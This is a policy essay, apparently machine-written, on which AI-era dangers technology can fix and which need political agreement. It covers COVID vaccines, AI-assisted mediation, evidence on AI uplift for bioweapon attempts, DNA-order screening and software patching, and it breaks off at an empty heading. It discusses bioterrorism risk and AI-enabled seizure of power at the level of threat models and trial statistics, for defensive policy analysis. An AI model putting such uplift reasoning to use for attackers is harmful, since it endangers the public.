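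His best-known example is a pasture that anyone may use. Suppose ten herdsmen share it, and each extra cow earns its owner £100 but does £150 of damage to the grazing, spread equally among them. The owner bears only £15 of the damage and gains £85, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each earns £100 and loses £150. Better grass would let the pasture feed more cattle, but once the herdsmen had filled the extra space they would face the same choice. Electronic ear tags could make a limit on cattle cheap to enforce, but the herdsmen would still have to agree on the limit. AI companies that refuse to pause alone are in a similar position.

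Hardin's main subject was population growth, which he thought had no technical solution. Weinberg thought the intrauterine device made it a much less hopeless problem. They disagreed partly because they attributed population growth to different causes. Contraception helps if families have more children than they want, but not if they want more than the world can support. People therefore need to know what causes a danger before they can say whether it has a technical fix.

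In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed three rules for recognising a promising fix, which they illustrated by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

- The tool itself should contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine does, so it works even in a badly run health system. A reading method depends on the teacher and the child as well.
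- People should be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in one year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Educators still disagree about which way of teaching reading works best.
- Research should improve a standard technique that already exists. Vaccines have had one for more than two centuries, while reading lessons have no equivalent.

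These rules have exceptions. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz) points out that Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard technique to build on. Meeting all three rules doesn't guarantee success, because research always involves chance. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out unpromising approaches. A government may still get a useful invention from a project that breaks the rules, but it should not rely on having one in time.

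### Four questions to ask about a tool

These arguments lead to four questions that a government could ask before it relies on a tool to remove a danger.

1. Do researchers understand what causes the harm and how the tool would stop it?
2. Does the tool work without everyone's cooperation?
3. Can people measure its success without dispute?
4. Does anyone powerful lose by it?

A tool is probably a technical fix if engineers understand how it works, it protects its users even when others don't have it, its results can be measured, and nobody benefits from the problem it solves. A smoke alarm comes close to meeting all four conditions. Engineers know how smoke sets it off, it protects a family whose neighbours have none, anyone can count deaths in fires, and hardly anybody profits from house fires. A tool that automatically removes misinformation from social media fits the conditions much less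 well, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation and some politicians benefit from it.

Better technology can change which dangers need political decisions. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* describes the hope that cheap clean energy could let countries avoid fighting over who must cut emissions. If clean energy costs less than fossil fuel, every country has its own reason to adopt it. Countries no longer have to divide the burden of cutting emissions, although coal mine owners still lose money.

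A technology may also lack powerful opponents because it mainly benefits people who are already rich and powerful. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, asked whether new technology does this in an unequal society. For example, a security tool that only large banks can afford will meet little resistance, but it won't protect a village school.

### What happened with COVID-19 vaccines

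COVID-19 vaccines show that inventing a tool and getting it to people can be different kinds of problem. Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine's design with US government scientists two days later. The United Kingdom approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, and US regulators authorised Moderna's on 18 December. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, attributes the speed partly to decades of earlier research on messenger RNA, the genetic material in both vaccines.

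Moderna needed two days to design its vaccine and another 340 to get it authorised. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. Trials took most of the remaining time, because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. Governments saved months by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. That was a political decision, since taxpayers would have lost the money if the trials had failed.

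A vaccinated person had much better protection against severe disease even if the neighbours refused the vaccine. Stopping the spread needed far more cooperation. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share of people who must take a vaccine to stop it is:

share = (1 − 1/*R*) / *E*

Here *R* is the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, and *E* is the fraction of transmission that the vaccine prevents. With *R* at 3, a vaccine that prevents 95% of transmission must reach 70% of people to stop the epidemic, while one that prevents 75% must reach 89%. If a new variant raises *R* to 6, the weaker vaccine cannot do so even if everyone takes it. A better vaccine can thus make up for some refusals, and a more infectious variant makes cooperation more important.

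Trust divided along political lines. In September 2021 the health research organisation KFF found that 90% of Democrats in the United States had received at least one dose, compared with 58% of Republicans. Clinical trials had clearly measured the vaccines' benefits, but much of the dispute was about whether governments and employers could require vaccination. Pielke adds that successful vaccines can lose support, because people who have never seen polio may not fear it. He suggests that overcoming such hesitancy may depend more on trust in public health than on visible results.

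Unlike inventing Covid-19 vaccines, distributing them widely would have required rich countries to give up early doses and companies to give up some of their exclusive rights. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and similar protections. Its members agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, so the negotiation took nearly twice as long as developing the vaccines. By the end of 2021, about 58% of people worldwide had received a dose, but fewer than 10% of people in low-income countries had, according to Our World in Data.

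Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year from 8 December 2020, based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which include unrecorded COVID-19 deaths. They also estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its people by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization had hoped.

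In *Impact of the 100 Days Mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (2024), Barnsley and colleagues used a model to estimate that 8.3 million more deaths would have been prevented if a vaccine had been ready within 100 days of recognising the threat, a target set later. With extra investment in factories and health systems, the estimate rose to 11 million.

By these estimates, developing vaccines faster would help, at least against a natural pandemic. But AI could provide only part of the speedup, because reaching the 100-day target would also require regulators to accept shorter trials and governments to pay for factories that sit idle between pandemics. People might also trust a vaccine developed in 100 days less than one developed in eleven months. More of them would then refuse it, which would reduce the benefit.

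### Where AI writers draw the line

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar distinction in October 2024, two years before he called for slower development. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asked what "powerful AI" could do in the five to ten years after it arrives. He meant an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks of AI, uses the same definition.

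Amodei borrowed from economics the idea that more intelligence may add little to a task if something else is holding it up, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He listed several possible obstacles. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and physical laws set limits. People also get in the way through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He expected AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually, though not all at once.

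Amodei was most hopeful about biology. He estimated that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concluded that a lack of ingenuity had delayed many discoveries that were already possible.

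Amodei was less confident about poverty, because he saw corruption and weak institutions as human problems that a clever plan might not overcome. He also saw "no strong reason" to expect AI to help peace and democracy the way it would help health. Both sides of a conflict can use AI, and it may be especially useful to autocrats for propaganda and surveillance. Medicine usually has no human opponents who could use the same AI, but it does when people engineer diseases.

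Amodei proposed a political answer, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI by securing its supply of chips and keeping chips from rivals, then share the benefits with countries that joined its side. But a rival that fears the coalition's military strength has a reason to race harder. Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, the two defence advisers Hardin quoted, described this problem in the nuclear arms race, where both sides kept gaining military power and losing security. By 2026 Amodei also wanted democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

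In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought respond to the view that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence would make all other preparation pointless and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. They accept this argument for some research. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, a scientist who searches for drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

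Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. An AI may be able to distort public debate before it can help anyone govern such systems. A small group could use a moderately capable AI to take over a country. By the time a superintelligence existed, that group would control it and have no reason to use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities to act also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how large drone armies later become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If governments adopt a poor rule now, it may therefore still apply when AI makes space far more valuable.

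Institutions also take time to act, and AI may not be able to speed them up much. A new treaty can take years to negotiate, and a politician's term in office lasts years. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological progress in ten years, with people thinking no faster than they do now. At ten times its historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the United States would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

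A third kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, because the winner will have little reason to share. The United States and China might agree now to share power whichever of them wins, since most countries would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it.

Such a deal is fragile because it can become impossible if both countries overestimate their chances of winning. Suppose that each country values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so that each additional unit matters less than the one before. A country that expects to win everything with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise, will accept any guaranteed share above *p*². If both countries put their chances at 50%, each will accept anything above 25%, and many deals are possible. If both put their chances at 75%, each demands more than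 56%, and no division can satisfy them. The countries also need a way to hold the winner to its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as very challenging.

### Whether AI can help with the politics

AI may still make some problems that need a political decision easier to solve. Two countries may fail to agree because they misunderstand each other, because neither will reveal what it could accept, or because neither trusts the other to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help with all three. For example, each country could confidentially tell an AI delegate the least it would accept. The delegates would then negotiate, report the deal and delete everything else.

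*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial of AI mediation, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best combined ranking. Members then criticised this statement, and the AI revised it.

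Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and views within each group moved closer together. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the AI would do better than a professional. Participants also gave up nothing by agreeing, since a group can endorse a statement about taxes, for example, without anyone paying more tax.

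In a later and larger project, in early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted online on about 4,000 proposals for the area's future. They used Polis, a tool from the Computational Democracy Project, whose work Amodei had cited as an early example of AI-assisted consensus. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to summarise the results. More than half of the proposals had at least 80% support. The vote showed local leaders which ideas were popular, but the residents who chose to take part may not have represented everyone, and popular proposals still have to compete for money.

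AI may also change beliefs that hinder agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. A government could use such a system to answer worries about a vaccine, but swindlers could use it too. People who know this may stop listening to any AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such distrust could lead them to ignore useful advice.

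Better forecasts should help when people disagree about facts. If two parties dispute how many jobs a new AI system would destroy, a forecaster with a good record could bring their estimates closer together. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could earn people's trust as a forecaster on questions they can later check. But forecasts can make agreement harder. A deal between countries that each have an even chance of winning a race may collapse if one of them learns from a reliable forecast that it will win. Similarly, workers and employers might agree on generous insurance against job losses while nobody knows whose jobs will go, but once people know, those whose jobs are safe have less reason to pay for it.

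Verification could have a larger effect, because it addresses the fear of being cheated. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of biological weapons, which most major countries would probably prefer that nobody had. Inspectors cannot easily check every laboratory, but an AI inspector could search a laboratory's records, report only whether it had found a violation, and keep everything else secret. Such a system might also help outside evaluators examine AI companies without exposing trade secrets. Both sides would still have to trust the inspector's software and decide how to punish a violation.

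None of this creates an acceptable deal where none exists. If a seller wants at least £80 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to £100, a mediator can help them agree. If the seller wants at least £110, the mediator can only help them find out sooner that they won't agree. Somebody then has to give way, find extra money or appeal to an authority that can impose a decision.

AI advice also has to reach the people who make decisions. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public models. Governments can change their purchasing and security rules, train staff, and demand systems that do not flatter their users. But if officials come to rely on AI without being able to judge its advice, they may gradually hand over decisions they meant to keep.

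### Measures against the three dangers

The four questions work better for particular measures than for whole dangers. Measures against terrorism, for instance, include air filters, which a school can install on its own, and restrictions on AI models, which companies will resist. In the table below, "technical" means that an organisation can use a tool to protect itself without a wider agreement. "Both" means that a tool would help but depends on a decision about who pays, who takes part or who has authority.

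| Danger | Measure | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Filters that clean indoor air | Technical | They protect everyone in a building, whatever people believe or do |
| Terrorism | Vaccines against a new virus | Both | AI can speed up design, but governments decide who gets the first doses |
| Terrorism | Repair of software flaws | Both | AI can find flaws, but small organisations need money and staff to install repairs |
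| Terrorism | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Both | Software can flag an order, but a buyer can go to any supplier that does not check |
| Terrorism | Limits on the release of dangerous AI models | Political | Companies lose sales and honest users lose access |
| Supply-chain breakdown | Early warning of shortages | Technical | A firm benefits even if its competitors have no such system |
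| Supply-chain breakdown | Backup power for warehouses | Technical | It works without anyone else's help, and its success is easy to see |
| Supply-chain breakdown | Larger reserves of medicine | Political | Someone must pay for stock that may expire unused |
| Supply-chain breakdown | Sharing of scarce goods between countries | Political | One country's extra supply is another's loss |
| Erosion of institutions | Records of where a recording came from | Both | Cameras can create them, but platforms must display them and viewers must trust them |
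| Erosion of institutions | AI help with court backlogs | Both | AI can sort and summarise cases, but legislators must decide what only a judge may do |
| Erosion of institutions | Support for people who lose their jobs | Political | Taxpayers and employers have to agree on who pays |
| Erosion of institutions | Limits on any one group's control of powerful AI | Political | Those who expect to gain power will resist, and more strongly as they gain it |

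## Whether AI helps terrorists before it protects the public

Terrorism challenges the view that faster progress reduces danger, because attackers can often use a new AI capability before defences are in place. Biological attacks are the most serious case. A contagious disease could kill far more people than a bomb and spread for weeks before anyone noticed.

### How common attacks are

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Deaths fell by 28% from the year before, and both deaths and incidents were at their lowest since 2007. In the West, however, deaths rose by 280% to 57. Mappr's *Mapped*, a summary of the same index, reports that lone attackers have carried out 93% of fatal attacks there since 2021. A lone attacker has no colleagues to supply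 the expertise he lacks, so a chatbot might help him more than it would help an organised group.

These totals show no sign that AI has made terrorism more common, but they are a poor measure of the risk from rare, very large attacks. If AI added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, deaths would rise by an average of 1,000 a year, almost a fifth of the 2025 total, yet the recorded totals would not change in most decades.

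Two attacks in 2025 involved chatbots. On 1 January a US soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, injuring seven people. Local police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers were already public. In May a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who set it off and injured four others. US investigators said he too had asked an AI chat program about explosives. Both men seem to have used the chatbots as search engines.

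Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which AI helped. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published in October 2026, also found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own.

### What an attacker needs

A biological attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, knows how, can get the materials and has the practical skill. Very few people meet all four conditions. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer was that most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have deep expertise in biology.

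Suppose one person in a million wants to start an epidemic and, independently, one in 10,000 is able to. In a world of 8 billion people, fewer than one person on average would both want to and be able to. If AI made one person in 1,000 able to, there would be about eight. Amodei fears that AI could give this ability to people who so far have had only the intent.

AI has changed knowledge the most. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models already match or exceed human experts on a set of computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet.

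Even on written tests, though, novices do not make full use of a model's capabilities. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61%. The novices may have asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise the right answers.

AI changes the other three conditions less. Chatbots cannot supply restricted materials, and suppliers can still refuse orders. AI probably has little effect on intent, although this is hard to measure. Investigations of radicalised young people have tripled since 2021, according to Mappr, but that trend began before chatbots were widely used.

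The disputed condition is skill, which includes steady hands and the ability to notice when an experiment is going wrong. People mostly learn these by practice. Skill also includes judgment about what to try next, which AI models are still weak at. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents records from real drug and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next step. The best two met about 41% of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. Tests with one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it.

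Weakness at a few steps matters because an attack fails if any step fails. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of a plan with seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working. The whole plan succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI made one step certain to work and didn't change the others, the plan's chance of success would rise only to 1.6%. If it raised every step to 70%, the plan's chance would be about 8%, ten times the original. Modest help with every step would therefore be more dangerous than excellent help with planning alone.

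### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled virus production. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

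| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the best-performing core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completion of the core tasks that the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completion of the core tasks that outside forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish.

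So few people succeeded that one or two lucky participants could have changed the headline result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

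In some respects, the work in the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory whose inventory included the right materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into a single project or hide what they were doing.

The result surprised people who had relied on test scores. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's researchers. In the laboratory, participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

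That explanation matters because developers can correct wrong advice faster than people can learn manual skills. Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the core tasks (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They found that 60 of the 77 participants with AI got as far as requesting materials. Active Site had recorded 56 of them as making the right choices, but only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

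The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, since the people who chose a workable approach may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find a larger effect, but nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

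### What developers found in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist and the higher CB-2 for help with new ones.

In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic said it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it falls short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 between the same two thresholds.

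Treating a model as past a threshold is partly a precaution and does not show that anyone could build a weapon with its help. Outsiders also have trouble checking the judgment. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's CB-2 assessment depends heavily on tests that people have to run. These tests are slow and expensive to repeat for every new model.

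Biologists who test chatbots for AI companies have been more alarmed. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said that one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. Other experts still thought an attack would take considerable expertise.

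The 2026 findings suggest that trained biologists may be a more important group to study than novices. A lack of practical skill held back Active Site's participants, but trained biologists already have much of that skill and can tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. There appears to be no public trial of how much AI helps them in a laboratory.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

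In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Defences against a biological attack can reduce any of the three. If four independent defences each halved the expected harm, together they would cut it to one-sixteenth, so no single defence needs to be perfect.

Screening reduces the threat by making materials harder to get. Companies that make DNA to order check the customer and the requested DNA before making it. According to Transformer, suppliers with about 80% of the market already did this in early 2025. The rest could undercut them and may win orders by skipping the checks. For this reason Gammack, who heads a supplier that screens, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should make screening compulsory.

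AI can help screen DNA orders. Most systems compare an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, which works less well for designs that have no close natural relative. Software that predicts what a sequence does could catch more of these designs. US rules were due to adopt this approach on 13 October 2026, but the government had not issued the promised guidance by the start of that month (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

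On 5 November the White House replaced those rules with a national policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the suppliers' screening software. People who break the rules can lose their funding and may be unable to receive more for up to five years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

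The policy does not cover private laboratories or individuals, and only Congress can extend it to them. Bipartisan bills are before the House and the Senate. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also worries about the many DNA machines already in use, because the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much new work, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

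The White House issued the policy 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy takes full effect only in October 2027. If AI models' time horizons double every four months, they would double six times between the missed deadline and that date. Better AI would have shortened this delay very little, since most of the work is agreeing on rules, certifying companies and finding money.

Other countries can benefit from American screening rules without passing their own. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening if they need it to sell in the United States. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening measures.

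### Finding an outbreak early

If an attack succeeds, the response cannot begin until someone notices the attack. A team called the Nucleic Acid Observatory uses software to search the genetic material in wastewater for signs of new viruses. In early 2025 its co-lead, Jeff Kaufman, told the publication Transformer that within six months the team could detect an obviously engineered virus before about 1% of people had caught it. He thought that would be early enough to make a pandemic less severe, though too late to prevent one.

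AI can speed up the analysis. Radical Numerics says it has a model that recognises both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. But the software can analyse only the samples that someone collects. Detecting a disease when 0.1% of the population is infected, instead of 1%, would probably require many more sampling sites and more frequent tests. If infections doubled every week, the earlier detection would give the authorities a little over three more weeks.

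The US government has cut some biodefence funding and left key posts empty, SFist reported in April 2026. The United Kingdom, by contrast, set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that autumn to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is too new to have results.

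### Vaccines in time

Vaccine design was already fast before AI, with Moderna taking two days to design its COVID-19 vaccine, but AI can speed up laboratory work on manufacturing. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it planned 36,000 tests of ways to produce proteins without living cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that this cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40% over six months. If robots take over more of the hands-on work, laboratories that serve outside customers will have as much reason as DNA suppliers to check who their customers are.

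Even a vaccine that meets the target of 100 days may come too late. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its discovery. Suppose a government wants a vaccine before a new disease has infected 1% of the US population, or about 3.4 million people. The table shows how early scientists would have to recognise the disease, not counting the time needed to distribute doses.

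| Infections double every | Vaccine takes | People infected when scientists must recognise the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 100 days | About 170 |
| Week | 50 days | About 24,000 |
| Two weeks | 100 days | About 24,000 |
| Two weeks | 50 days | About 290,000 |

Finding 170 infected people in a country of 340 million would be extremely unlikely. Halving the speed of the spread helps exactly as much as halving the time it takes to develop the vaccine, and it does not require shorter trials.

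Funding also limits vaccine development. In August 2025 the US health department announced it was winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, which may leave fewer American programmes to use better AI design tools. Commenting on the new screening policy in November 2026, Gronvall called for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also help against natural epidemics.

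### Masks and clean air

Respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air, and air filters in schools and offices can slow the spread of a disease from the first day of an outbreak, before anyone has identified it. An attacker cannot easily use AI to design a pathogen that gets past them. Manufacturers already know how to make both. Glycol vapours may also reduce the spread of respiratory disease indoors, and Transformer described them as close to wider commercial use.

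These measures also make vaccines more effective. In the simple epidemic model used above for COVID-19, a vaccine that prevents 75% of transmission must reach 89% of people if each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air lowers that number to two, the vaccine must reach only 67%.

AI can do little to speed this up. It might find cheaper filter materials or work out which rooms need filters most, but someone still has to buy and install them. Factories also need time to build up supplies of respirators, so a hospital that orders them after an outbreak starts will be competing with other hospitals for a limited supply. Gronvall's call for more preparation suggests that spending still lagged in late 2026, more than a year and a half after Casagrande complained of weak demand.

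### What this means for the argument about speed

These defences are a weaker argument for acceleration than its supporters might hope. AI can improve screening software, wastewater analysis and vaccine design, but the slowest steps are legislation, trials, manufacturing and purchasing. Faster AI research alone would therefore give attackers new help sooner without bringing most of the protection forward by as much. Supporters' best reply is that AI has so far given attackers little help in the laboratory, where it matters, and that AI-designed treatments could eventually save many more lives than terrorists take.

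The case for slowing AI down is stronger for screening than for respirators and clean air, because tougher checks are due in October 2027. If models that could greatly help an attacker arrived after that, the attacker would face those checks, at least at suppliers that follow the federal rules. Respirators and clean air have no schedule, because few governments have committed to buying them. For these defenses, delay postpones the danger without reducing it, unless people use the time to place orders.

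Developers can limit what a model will answer instead of slowing its development, but these limits also hinder people working to protect the public. According to HLTH (2026), Anthropic sends many biology and chemistry questions asked of Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A vaccine researcher may then get a weaker answer than Fable 5 could have given. Checking researchers' identities and giving them fuller access would reduce this problem.

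Building defences first has the strongest support. Masks, filters and wastewater monitoring would be worth having even if AI never helped terrorists. The technology mostly exists, which also supports the fourth view, that the remaining obstacle is political. Legislators have to make screening compulsory for private buyers and fund equipment that may go unused for years.

How urgent this is depends mainly on how much current models help people in a real laboratory. The best way to find out would be to repeat Active Site's trial with each new generation of models, using harmless tasks and including trained biologists as well as novices. Each trial would need at least 700 participants, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%.

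If AI still made little difference to either group, governments could spend the next few years building defences without holding back the models. If the difference grew clearly from one generation of models to the next, governments could roughly estimate how many months remain before a lone attacker could do what now takes a skilled team. They could compare that with the time needed to put screening into force and get respirators to the people who need them. If the defences would take longer, the case for delaying the release of the most capable biology models would be strong.

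## Whether software repair keeps up with AI-assisted attack

Computer security is the easiest place to observe whether progress in AI protects people, because attacks on computers happen every day, while biological attacks are so rare that a change in their frequency could go unnoticed for decades. Computer security should also support the case for faster progress, because an AI that can find a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the program's maintainers. But an attacker can use a flaw at once, while users are safe from it only after someone has written a repair and they have installed it.

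### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do something its makers did not intend, such as opening patients' records without a password. A defender who finds one usually tells the program's maintainers privately. They check that the flaw is real, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it as an update. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the update on its own machines.

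Releasing an update creates a risk, because attackers can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. Organisations that have not installed the update may then be in more danger than before. According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in 2025 that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had already shrunk to days. The NCSC thought AI could cut that to hours.

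| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Reading code and testing programs | Checking which reports are real |
| Writing the repair | Drafting and testing new code | Review by the people responsible for the program |
| Releasing the repair | Preparing versions for different systems | Waiting for companies that have built the program into their own products |
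| Installing the repair | Listing the machines that need it | Testing it on site, interrupting services and replacing equipment too old to update |

The NCSC believes that AI has cut the time attackers need to search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. AI also helps defenders. In the pilot of DROMOS, a British government project, frontier AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Someone then has to check which flaws are real and repair them.

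This checking can overwhelm a small team. Much widely used software is free and depends on volunteers. Suppose a volunteer has five hours a week for security, and needs one hour to check a reported flaw and four more to repair a real one. One genuine report a week would fill that time. If people with AI tools send ten reports a week and half of them are false, checking them all would take ten hours, leaving no time for repairs. An AI that drafts repairs would help little unless it could also sort the reports reliably.

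Installation is slow because it happens separately in thousands of places. On 21 October 2026, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, urged organisations to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and to check devices that have PHP built in (*Hot topics*, 2026). A hospital may not know which of its devices contain PHP, and once it finds out, it may have to wait for each manufacturer's update. Four weeks later the agency asked operators to check their systems for a critical flaw in Java, another widely used language. Between the two warnings, it reported successful attacks on cooling-system controls and noted that not every operator had taken the precautions it recommended.

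### When discovery outruns installation

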